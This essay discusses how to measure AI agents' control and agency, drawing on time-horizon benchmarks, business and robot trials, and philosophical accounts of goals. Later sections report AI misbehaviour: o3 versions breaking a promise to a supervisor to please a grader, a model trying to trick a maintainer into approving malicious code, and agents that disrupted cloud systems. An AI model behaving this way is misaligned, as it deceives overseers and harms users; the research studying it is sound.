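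METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines an agent's time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the task length at which the agent should succeed with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert four hours.

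METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the agent's results on tasks of many lengths. In the model that METR (2026) describes, the probability of success on a task of length *t* is

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* reflects how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other reliability *p* is then *h*(1/*p* − 1)<sup>1/*β*</sup>. Suppose *h* is four hours. If *β* = 1, the 80% horizon is one hour and the 99% horizon is less than two and a half minutes. If *β* = 0.5, even the 80% horizon is only 15 minutes. A headline figure of four hours therefore tells us little about an agent that has to be dependable.

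According to the commentator Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the 80% horizon of the best models rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview. The trend is more certain than the individual figures. METR (2026) enlarged its set of software tasks to 228 in January. Of the 31 tasks that were eight hours or longer, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about human times and found that the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people.

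A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

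These tests vary the task much more than the circumstances. They are good evidence of what Kelley calls content sensitivity, because the same agent writes a different program when asked for one. They give less reason to think the agent would still succeed if its files changed or its tools broke halfway through.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's latest update, also covers work that a computer cannot easily check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Part of the reason may be that a coding agent gets feedback when its code fails a test, but no similar signal shows that a proposed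 experiment is not worth doing.

### How much of a company's work can agents do alone?

Companies have begun to publish how often AI agents succeed at the companies' own work, which is messier than benchmark tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed research tasks without help. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

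The rates also differ greatly by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from the same research reported in TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Some categories may overlap.

| Type of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
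| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

If an agent were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of work, doubling the length of a task would square its success rate. A rate of 46% on three-hour tasks would become 21% on six-hour tasks, but OpenAI's figure for the longer tasks is 35%. Perhaps the agents repair many of their mistakes, which would be a sign of control. Or some types of task may be easy for them and others hard, regardless of length. Testers could check by introducing faults and counting how often the agents recover.

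Because success falls so slowly as tasks get longer, it also rises slowly as they get shorter. If we take three and six hours as typical lengths for OpenAI's two groups of tasks, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 20 minutes but an 80% horizon of only about 17 minutes. Agents that often complete tasks lasting hours would therefore still fail at about one in five 17-minute tasks.

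Naam's figures for 80% success are similar, at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for impossible tasks and broken tools. He concludes that the benchmark charts badly mislead people about real work. By his estimate, the benchmark trend implies task lengths for current models that are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one. Part of this gap arises because METR measures task length by how long generally skilled programmers take, and a specialist might need only a tenth of that time. But even a tenfold correction would leave a factor of three or four. Naam is probably right that benchmarks overstate how dependable agents are at work, though the benchmarks may still be accurate for the tasks they contain.

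Success rates also don't measure how much work people still do. At Google DeepMind, AI writes over 75% of production code, but about 88% of code changes in September 2026 still needed a person to steer or contribute, and people check every change before release. These figures come from a Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). Both percentages can be true because an agent can write nearly all of a change and still need someone to choose the approach or fix the last error. People delegated 7.5% of changes completely in April and 11.9% in September. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on the company's newest model, found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole.

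The Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton looked for the effect of this human work across more than 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) reports that they compared each company before and after it adopted coding agents. Lines of code rose by 30%, but the rate at which companies completed whole features did not change significantly. Submitted changes took 49% longer to be accepted, and the share that reviewers sent back nearly doubled. AI tools helped review only 10.8% of changes.

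The study ends in March, and OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between then and October, so companies may need less reviewing now. The study is still good evidence that an agent can control whether code passes its tests without controlling whether a customer gets a working feature. Getting a working feature to a customer also depends on reviewers, and the agents gave them more work.

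### Running a business for weeks

A business is a harder test than a single program, since early mistakes affect later decisions and nobody says when the task is finished. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson gave language models a simulated vending machine, $500 and a daily fee to pay. The models had to find suppliers, order stock and set prices over many simulated weeks, with no human help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, ended its five runs with an average of $2,218 in money and stock, and $476 in the worst run, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task.

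Every model had runs that went badly wrong. A model might act as if a delivery had arrived when it had not, fail to sell anything, and then spend the rest of the run writing irrelevant complaints instead of checking its stock. These failures did not clearly coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so running out of memory does not explain them. The individual decisions were not difficult, but the models did not keep working toward their goal.

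In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude found suppliers and took orders, while people restocked the shelves. Customers talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. It also ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that it could have bought for $15. The shop lost money. Customers trying to change the result were a disturbance that the simulation did not contain.

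Both sets of results come from models from early 2025 or before, and later models are far more capable, so the scores are out of date. But the contrast between a good average and a disastrous worst run still matters for any agent that works for weeks without supervision. A single bad run could bankrupt the agent's owner, so the owner needs to know how often bad runs occur.

### Robots in unfamiliar places

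A robot has to deal with physical circumstances that nobody has organized into files for it. For decades, most industrial robots succeeded by avoiding this problem. Engineers fixed the position of every part so that the robot could repeat the same movement. Such a robot can be extremely reliable, but only in a very small set of circumstances.

Robots that run on models similar to language models can cope with more variety. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested a model called π0.5 on wheeled robots with two arms, in homes that had not appeared in its training data. The rooms, furniture and objects varied. The robots put dishes in sinks, wiped up spills and made beds, following general instructions such as "clean the kitchen". They made mistakes, but the test showed that they could do chores in a house without having practised there.

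Reliability over many repetitions is a separate problem, which Physical Intelligence addressed in November 2025 with its model π\*0.6. People took over by remote control when a robot made a mistake, and the model learned from these corrections as well as from its own successes and failures. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding varied laundry, this training more than doubled the number of tasks a robot completed per hour and roughly halved its failure rate.

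Damage to the robot itself is a more severe disturbance than a strange kitchen. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Antoine Cully and colleagues damaged the legs of a six-legged robot that had already worked out a large store of gaits in simulation. The robot tried a few of the promising ones, measured how well each worked, and found a usable new gait in under two minutes, without any repairs.

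### Does a model use the abilities it has?

Success rates do not show whether an agent failed because it lacked an ability or because it had the ability and did not use it. Charlie, the professional archer in Mayr and Vetter's example, would score poorly because he was fooling around rather than because he lacked skill.

Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define "goal-directedness" as how fully a model uses its abilities toward a given goal, which is narrower than correcting for disturbances. Their tasks were set in a simulated world of toy blocks. In one, a model had to build a tall tower but could learn the blocks' heights only from an imprecise measuring tool. A model that made full use of its abilities would measure each block several times before choosing.

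The experimenters first tested each model on the separate parts of a task, such as measuring, estimating and stacking. From these results they calculated how well the model would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compared this with its actual score. In an invented example, choosing at random would score 20 points, and a model whose abilities are good enough for 80 points scores 65. It has achieved 45 of the 60 points above the random score that its abilities allow, or 75%. A weaker model whose abilities are good enough for only 50 points, and that scores 50, has achieved 100%.

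Most of the models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not make full use of their abilities. The shortfall was fairly consistent for a given model across different tasks, and it did not simply follow overall performance. Prompts that urged the models to try harder, or discouraged them, made only a moderate difference. The consistency suggests that Everitt and colleagues measured a real feature of the models. But their method assumes that a model that can do each part of a task can also combine the parts. Combining them may be a separate ability, and some of the apparent lack of effort could be a lack of that ability.

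*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Rauno Arike and colleagues, 2025), a slightly later paper, tested whether agents keep to an assigned goal over time when exposed to pressure toward competing ones. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to some degree.

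Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, argue that most benchmarks for AI agents do not separate intelligence from agency. They propose measuring three properties: how rigid a system's preferences are, how far it can proceed without asking people, and how long it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles. Their method, which they have not yet tested, would look for these properties in a model's internal activity instead of its behaviour. If agency means what a system can do, a purely internal measure could not replace success rates, since a system may persist for days without making progress.

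### Comparison with an animal

A brown rat can bring about only a small range of results, such as finding food, making a nest, avoiding predators and raising young. But it can do these things in a sewer, a barn or the hold of a ship, and even in places where no rat has lived before. A coding agent can bring about a far wider range of results on request, but only where people have provided a computer, readable files, working tools and permission to use them. In Kelley's terms, the agent is more content sensitive and the rat is more circumstantially robust.

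Rats and AI agents also differ in what counts as damage and who repairs it. A rat that loses a toe learns to walk without it while the wound heals. An AI agent can often restore a file it deleted or work around a broken tool, but if the server fails, a person has to replace it. An engineer can restore the model exactly from a backup copy, but nobody can do that for a rat. Like the rat, Cully's robot learns to use a damaged body, but it cannot heal.

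"Time without support" can mean time without instructions or time without upkeep. An agent may work for hours without instructions, yet it needs electricity and working hardware throughout. A wild rat needs neither instructions nor upkeep from anyone, for its whole life. (Whether an agent has to maintain itself is a further question.)

These comparisons don't establish whether the rat or the coding agent has more control overall. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel profile AI agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, and generality. Such a profile helps people decide which system to use. Someone choosing a system to inspect a flooded tunnel should care how well it recovers from damage, while someone choosing one to build a new payroll system should care about the range of programs it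 can write.

### Why control matters for safety

A system that controls an outcome can do harm whether or not it wants or understands anything. In a security test that Fourie describes, an unreleased Anthropic model called Mythos 5 tried to deceive the maintainer of a software project into approving malicious code. The maintainer had the same problem whether or not the model truly intended to deceive anyone. The more circumstances in which a system can reach a harmful result, the less likely an ordinary obstacle is to stop it.

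Machines that must act quickly are harder for people to supervise. Chai and Railton point out that a driverless taxi sometimes has to decide in a split second how to avoid an accident, with no time to consult a human controller. People can test the vehicle beforehand and examine its record afterwards, but they can't approve each action.

Low control can also be dangerous. Chin and colleagues mention AI agents that accidentally shut down Amazon's cloud systems while working on the systems' code, which disrupted communications around the world. Like the thermostat with swapped wires, those agents had a great deal of influence but too little control over its effects. Boddy and Joseph therefore suggest limits that depend on the setting. In critical infrastructure, they would let an agent be persistent, so that it is reliable, but restrict how far it can proceed without people.

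Chin and colleagues approach safety by asking what people can still control. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever we do. They call whatever sets the goal an "entity", such as a person, a company or a research community, and whatever the entity uses to reach the goal a "system". The two can overlap or be entirely separate. This definition is stricter than the one for functional control, which requires a target but does not require the controller to have set it.

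So people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If lawyers and litigants flood a court with fake evidence made by AI, the judges may no longer be able to settle cases reliably, even though no AI system has taken over the court or has any goal concerning it. The court faces more disturbances than it can deal with, which is a failure of requisite variety. People can also lose the ability to reach a goal by letting their own skills decline, or by dismissing staff whose work AI turns out to be unable to do. The software companies in Chen and Stratton's study may have had a mild version of the court's problem, with more changes arriving than reviewers could handle as quickly as before. But the rate of completed features did not fall significantly, so the study shows strain on the companies' control rather than a loss of it.

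One objection is that this makes "loss of control" far too common. A flood, a strike or a badly designed form can also stop a court from settling cases, and people who warn about losing control of AI usually mean something graver and harder to reverse. Chin and colleagues accept that such losses have existed for a long time. They reply, in effect, that control comes at different levels and always belongs to someone in particular, so a court that struggles to settle cases for a month need not threaten a country's control over its laws. That separates small losses from large ones, but measuring how permanent a loss is would also require something like the scales of severity and persistence that Chin and colleagues note Charlotte Stix and colleagues proposed in 2025.

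The definition also allows people to stay in control of what they care about without directly controlling every AI system. A city that can run its water supply by hand does not depend on being able to command the software that normally runs it. This fallback works well if the software merely fails, but less well if the system keeps pursuing a conflicting result and adapts when people switch to the manual pumps. How well a fallback protects people therefore depends partly on how much control the AI system has.

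## Does a machine pursue its own goals or its maker's?

A coding agent may control a far wider range of results than a bacterium does, but it writes a payroll system because a company told it to, while a bacterium looks for food without being told. Many philosophers think this difference decides which of them is an agent. On their view, an organism has intrinsic goals, which come from its own organisation or history, while a machine has only derived goals, which a maker or user gave it. If agency requires intrinsic goals, a machine's success rate cannot show that it is an agent.

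### Where a goal comes from and whom it serves

According to Nahas, Immanuel Kant thought that organisms and artifacts both have an intricate order that looks designed. But organisms, unlike artifacts, also grow, repair themselves and reproduce. A knife is for cutting only because somebody made it or uses it for that, whereas an organism's own activity seems to direct it toward growth, survival and reproduction.

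In *Organisms ≠ Machines*, Nicholson (2013) uses the distinction to attack the common view in biology that organisms are machines. He accepts that both work toward ends, but argues that a machine's end comes from outside it and that reaching this end is useful to a maker or user. An organism acts on its own behalf and ultimately serves no purpose except to maintain its own organisation. He borrows an example from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin. The pump in an air conditioner circulates cooling fluid, which helps the machine work and so benefits its owner. An elephant's heart pumps blood, which benefits only the elephant. Nicholson concludes that the parts of both have functions, but that only the air conditioner has a function as a whole.

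This account combines a claim about where a goal comes from with a claim about whom it benefits, and a sheepdog is a problem for both. Breeders and trainers shaped its herding, and the farmer benefits from it. Nicholson says that people who domesticate animals and plants "hijack" their activity, giving them functions they would not have in nature. That seems right for a dairy cow, whose milk would otherwise feed a calf. But a sheepdog wants to herd, partly because of its breeders. Few people would conclude that the dog is not acting, or that the goal isn't its own. A goal can therefore come largely from other agents and benefit them, and still belong to the one who pursues it.

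Fulda, who adopts Nicholson's distinction, accepts that a guided missile is purposive, like a cheetah chasing a gazelle. Both turn when their target turns. On Fulda's account, the only reason the missile is not an agent is that a designer set its goal. Two systems could therefore respond identically to every disturbance even though only one of them was an agent. The can-do notion of agency rules this out, so anyone who prefers Fulda's account needs to explain why a goal's origin should matter to what the system is doing now.

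### The heating system and its builder

Kelley uses a building's heating system to ask whose goals a machine pursues. The system may be able to represent a temperature as something to bring about, or we may merely speak as if it does. Even if it can, the aim may belong to the system or to the person who built it. Kelley leaves both questions open.

The goal of a home heating system could belong to the system, its builder or the person who set it. The builder designed the system to hold whatever temperature the dial shows, and a tenant turned the dial to 20 degrees. If the tenant moves out and forgets about the heating, the system keeps the empty house at 20 degrees, although the builder never had a goal for this house and the tenant no longer cares about it. The setting still explains why the house warms up again after a cold night. The goal is in the machine, even if we call it derived because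 of how it got there.

A person's aim also doesn't prevent a machine from having control. In Kelley's example of the mind-reading doctor, you and the doctor both control your kick if you know about the doctor's tap and rely on it. Similarly, a tenant can control the temperature using a heating system that itself controls it in the functional sense.

Kelley suggests one way for an aim to belong to someone. When a dancer decides to improvise, the detailed aims that guide each movement are plausibly the dancer's own, even if they are unconscious, because they serve a conscious aim that the dancer has. A heating system has no wider aim for its setting to serve. A coding agent does have aims that serve wider ones, since it fixes a failing test to finish the payroll system. But the company wanted the payroll system, so it is still unclear whether that wider aim is the agent's own.

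### Dretske's argument from learning

In *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999), the philosopher Fred Dretske offered a reason why origins might matter. Butlin (2022) explains the argument in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. Dretske held that action is behaviour governed by thought, which requires a thought to cause the behaviour because of what the thought means. A shouted warning may set off an avalanche, but not because of what the words mean.

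Dretske compares three systems, each of which has an internal state that indicates something and also causes behaviour. In a thermostat, some part changes when the room gets cold, and that change switches on the heating. The part has this effect because a designer knew what the change indicated and connected it to the heater. The scarlet gilia is a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, so something inside it must track the season and trigger the change. Evolution made this connection because it helped earlier plants reproduce.

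The third system is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at some pellets and finds that the red ones taste good, and a connection forms between the visual state and pecking. The connection forms partly because the state indicates red pellets. If it had indicated gravel, the bird would not have learned to peck. So what the state indicated during the bird's own life helps explain why it now makes the bird peck. According to Dretske, the state has become a belief that there are red pellets, and the pecking is an action.

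Daniel Dennett objected that evolution or design could make the connection, so it isn't clear why learning has to. As Butlin notes, one can reply that thermostats and plants would otherwise count as agents, but this is unlikely to persuade anyone willing to count them. A better reply is that an agent should have some independence from the information that went into building it. Butlin accepts the learning requirement for the sake of argument and admits that a full defence would take more work.

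Part of that defence could be that learners, unlike thermostats and plants, can change their behaviour when it stops working. The bird would stop pecking at red pellets if they began to taste bad, but a gilia would go on responding to its signal even if the signal stopped tracking the season, and only later generations could change. The adaptation test that Kenton and colleagues propose would detect this difference. On this reading, Dretske's requirement is about control, because it concerns what a system can do when its behaviour fails. But a bird that had learned about red pellets and then lost the ability to learn would still meet Dretske's conditions, so that ability cannot be all he had in mind.

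### Machines that pass and organisms that fail

If the test is learning, the boundary no longer falls between organisms and machines. *E. coli* fails the test because evolution built the chemistry that makes it tumble less when attractant is increasing. Adaptation resets the cell's receptors, but the cell does not learn from this what to approach. Much animal behaviour also fails the test. A newly hatched sea turtle crawling toward the water for the first time has not learned to do so, and on Dretske's account it is not yet acting.

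Butlin argues that some machines meet all of Dretske's conditions. One is AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012 that learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. During training, it received an image, assigned a probability to each category, and then received the correct label, which an algorithm used to adjust its internal connections. Patterns of activity that correlated with pictures of pandas came to cause the output "panda" because of that correlation. Dretske had written in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed learning in artificial neural networks.

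Butlin does not think AlexNet is an agent. It has a function, as a heart does, but pursues no goal. He attributes the difference to how a system learns. In supervised learning, which produced AlexNet, the feedback specifies the correct output for each input, and the system's outputs do not affect which input comes next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is only a reward, and each action affects the situation the system faces next, so to do well, the system must learn which actions lead to situations where it can get more reward later.

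Butlin's main example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It estimates a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in situation *s*, namely the total reward it can expect to follow. After each action, it moves its estimate in the direction of the error

*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the immediate reward, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and *γ* is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

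In an invented game, a player can pick up either a coin, which is worth one point and ends the game, or a key, which is worth nothing but opens a chest worth ten points. Suppose *γ* is 0.9, every estimate starts at zero, and the program corrects half of each error. The first time the program takes the key and opens the chest, its estimate for opening the chest rises from 0 to 5, while its estimate for taking the key stays at zero. The next time it takes the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for the key rises to 2.25, which is already more than the coin is worth. With more practice, the estimate for the key approaches 9. The program learns to take the key because it leads to the chest, although nobody told it that taking the key was correct.

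Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental. He proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively as a result of a process that includes learning and is sensitive to how outputs contribute to later success. The table compares this proposal with Dretske's conditions. A dagger (†) marks an application to a new case.

| System | What connected its internal states to its behaviour | Meets Dretske's conditions | Agent on Butlin's view |
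|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A designer | No | No |
| Scarlet gilia | Evolution | No | No |
| *E. coli* | Evolution | No† | No† |
| AlexNet | Supervised learning | Yes | No |
| DQN | Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised copy of DQN | Supervised learning | Yes | No |

Once DQN has learned a game, engineers could record what it does in each situation and use supervised learning to train another program to do the same. The copy might play just as well, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because it did not learn from the results of its own moves. He also holds that DQN remains an agent after its engineers stop it from learning, whereas Kenton and colleagues generally deny agency to a fixed policy. If DQN and its copy now respond identically to every disturbance, they have the same degree of control, and the can-do notion does not distinguish between them. Butlin's distinction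 is worth knowing, but it concerns only how each program came to have its abilities.

Butlin applies the same reasoning to language models. A model that has only learned to predict the next word in existing text is not an agent, because its predictions during training never affected the text it saw next. But a model trained by reinforcement learning on whole coding tasks, where an early edit affects which errors turn up later, should qualify. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) goes further and argues that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

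Even so, DQN's designers chose the game score as its reward. Its goal is therefore intrinsic in that it comes from the program's own history of learning, but derived in that people arranged that history. Dretske's bird is in a similar position if an experimenter chose which pellets would taste good, although the experimenter did not make the bird enjoy palatable food.

### The case against current AI

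Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusions in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. They define basic agency as the capacity for goal-directed action that responds to the environment. They credit a bacterium with basic agency because it continually adjusts to its surroundings to survive. They deny it to current AI systems, including those that use reinforcement learning. Such a system optimises an outcome that its designers specified in advance, so they consider its goal-directedness more apparent than real. They leave open the possibility that future systems could be agents without being conscious.

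One argument is that models such as ChatGPT respond mechanically to prompts and cannot learn from experience as it happens. This is too sweeping for current AI agents, which can adapt within a single task even though their underlying model does not change.

The argument from fixed objectives is harder to dismiss, but it seems to apply to bacteria as well. An *E. coli* cell did not choose what attracts it, and it will follow an attractant even when it is not food. If a system must select or revise its basic objectives to be an agent, the bacterium probably isn't one either.

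Formosa and colleagues also compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values that the systems cannot critically examine. But this comparison supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. Somebody raised to serve others, who has never questioned it, may lack full autonomy but still acts. Imposed values are a reason to doubt that a system governs itself in the demanding sense that philosophers apply to adult humans, but not to deny it the basic agency of a bacterium. The remaining difference is that the bacterium's goal is its own survival, whereas the coding agent is not working toward a payroll program's survival.

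### Goals that nobody chose

The argument from fixed objectives also assumes that a trained system pursues the objective its designers specified. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The program learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. As long as the coin stayed there, nobody could tell from the program's score which of the two it had learned.

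Language models can diverge from their makers' intentions in a more sophisticated way. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's work. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. Both produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to tell them apart.

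Researchers changed what a model believed about the grader and watched whether its behaviour changed too. To change the belief, they trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, that presented the grader's preference as fact. They chose this over stating the preference in a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test. The documents described what the grader preferred but not how AI models behaved, so the model could not just imitate an example.

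A single new belief would have been hard to interpret. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain style of code and starts to use it, the model may simply have inferred that users like it as well. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred style *f* and that users preferred the alternative. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference

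rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f* − rate of *f* when the grader prefers the alternative

For example, if the first copy used *f* in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap in the grader's favour would be 30 percentage points. A model that always sided with users would have a negative gap.

They applied this method to several versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different stages of a single training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. On harmless matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, later versions tended to side more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set users against the leadership and didn't mention the grader, how much the model favored one over the other changed much less. So training had not simply made the model more responsive to authority in general.

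A second set of documents concerned honesty. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, which then turned out to be necessary for the task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), reports how often two versions of the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
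|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version was very honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and usually dishonest when it believed the opposite. It would have looked trustworthy in a test that happened to reward honesty.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose loyalties they already knew. They trained three models to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively, and on short programming tasks the method identified the right authority each time. The gap was also much larger for a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests (86 points) than for the unmodified model (33 points). They could not rule out that some feature of the documents favoured one authority, and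 the upward trend in o3 was stronger on some tasks than on others. Still, the controls make it likely that training increased o3's sensitivity to the grader. The tested versions had not yet gone through safety training, so the released o3 may behave differently.

### Is an unintended goal the system's own?

OpenAI did not want a model that broke promises to please a grader, so it did not choose this goal, if it is one. But an unintended goal need not be a system's own in any interesting sense. A thermostat with a faulty sensor might hold a room at 23 degrees when the dial is set to 20. Nobody chose 23, but we would call this a defect rather than the thermostat's own goal.

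The late version of o3 has a better claim to having its own goals than the faulty thermostat does. On Butlin's view, a system's goals depend on which behaviour its learning preserved and why, and reinforcement learning preserves behaviour that leads to reward. The model's behaviour also changed systematically with its beliefs about what the grader wanted, whereas the thermostat's error depends only on the fault. Pleasing the grader could be the model's own goal even though the grader determines what will please it, just as a person who lives to please others has that goal.

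One reason for caution is that a model could try to please the grader as a means to something else, such as keeping its developers from modifying it. Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to include pursuing reward either for its own sake or as a means, so their results don't establish that the model ultimately pursues reward. Another reason is that OpenAI built the grader and ran the training. The goal came from the model's history, but people arranged that history for their own purposes, much as breeders do with a sheepdog's.

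Nicholson's two kinds of purpose do not cover this case well. An extrinsic purpose should serve the maker or the user, but pleasing the grader by breaking promises serves neither. Nor does it evidently maintain the model's organisation, as an intrinsic purpose should. If trained systems can have goals that benefit neither their makers nor themselves, we cannot assume that every goal belongs either to the machine or to someone else.

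To find out which result a model controls, researchers need to test it in cases where the grader's criteria differ from the developers' aims. Two models may succeed equally often when the criteria match those aims, then pursue different results when they don't. A success rate measured only in the matching cases would not show which result each model controls.

### Did evolution give organisms their goals?

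Defenders of machine agency can also point out that organisms did not choose their basic goals. The biologist Ernst Mayr argued in 1974 that organisms are goal-directed because they follow a genetic program. In Nahas's description of this view, natural selection creates and modifies the program, and each organism uses it as it develops. If that is right, a bacterium, like a thermostat, got its goals from a process that ended before it existed.

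One answer is that natural selection has no goals. A thermostat's goal comes from a person who wanted a warm room, but a bacterium has no maker whose goal it could be pursuing. Nahas accordingly holds that a goal must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it, and criticises Mayr and the cyberneticists for missing this. But the same reasoning has an awkward consequence for o3. Nobody wanted it to please the grader at the expense of honesty, and the algorithm that adjusted it had no goals either. On Nahas's principle, either the goal originates in the model, which would then be an agent, or the model has no such goal and we only speak as if it did. We need some further difference between the model and the bacterium to choose the second option for the model alone.

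*Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) proposes that an organism produces its norms, the standards by which its states are good or bad for it, through its own regulation rather than merely inheriting them. It also reorganises these norms when conditions change. Small-scale processes in a cell give rise to large-scale variables, which then constrain those processes. A language model also has internal variables that shape its output, but engineers adjusted them to fit an outside objective, such as human ratings.

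Their most persuasive example is how *E. coli* responds to sugars and amino acids. These normally attract the cell, but it swims away when concentrations are high enough to upset its acidity or its balance of water and salts. The same substance can change from good to bad within one cell's life, depending on its effect on the cell. A heating controller, by contrast, keeps the same target of 20 degrees even if the heat is melting its wiring.

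Another of their examples supports a different conclusion. *E. coli* turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, because in its usual habitat warmth comes before a shortage of oxygen. When experimenters reversed this relationship, the bacteria evolved a weaker association between warmth and low oxygen. This took generations, so natural selection revised the response, rather than any cell's own regulation. Horibe and Suzuki make a similar point with fruit flies whose eyes and light receptors deteriorated over 1,400 generations in darkness. These cases show that evolution can revise what an organism inherits, which the defender of machine agency had already claimed.

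Evolution may have built in even the cell's retreat from too much sugar. An engineer could give a heating controller a second sensor that overrides the dial when the wiring gets hot, and we would hardly say the controller now generated its own norms. Horibe and Suzuki would reply that the override is one more rule from outside, whereas the cell reorganises itself in ways that no fixed description of its goal could predict. That would be an important difference, but it is hard to test, because a failure to predict a cell may only mean that we have not yet found the right description. Horibe and Suzuki accept that we still cannot give a complete description of this kind for living systems.

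Their evidence also includes simulated agents that evolved while competing for food and kept a pattern of behaviour from that competition when researchers later tested them alone. Horibe and Suzuki take this to show that the agents' behaviour reflected their own history and not the task the researchers had set. The program that ran past its coin and the model that pleased its grader are similar in this respect. So the claim that artificial systems only serve the objectives people give them is too strong, even on Horibe and Suzuki's own evidence.

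The remaining difference is what prompts a system to revise its goals. When sugar starts to harm *E. coli*, the cell's own condition changes what it pursues. A coding agent switches approaches because the first is not producing the payroll system. Neither has to reflect on its goals, but only the cell's revision serves its own needs. Horibe and Suzuki suggest that engineers who want artificial agents should therefore build systems that persist only as long as they maintain their own organisation.

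## Does the control have to come from inside the system?

Even if a machine's goals were its own, one might deny that it is an agent because something outside it controls it. Winning notes in *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control* that people usually control machines from outside. Someone switches on an electric fan, for example, and its parts run through a predictable sequence without any internal control. An organism has to control its own processes constantly to stay in working order. The contrast is rough, though, because a thermostat contains its own controller and organisms take much of their guidance from their surroundings.

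### Guidance from a surrounding field

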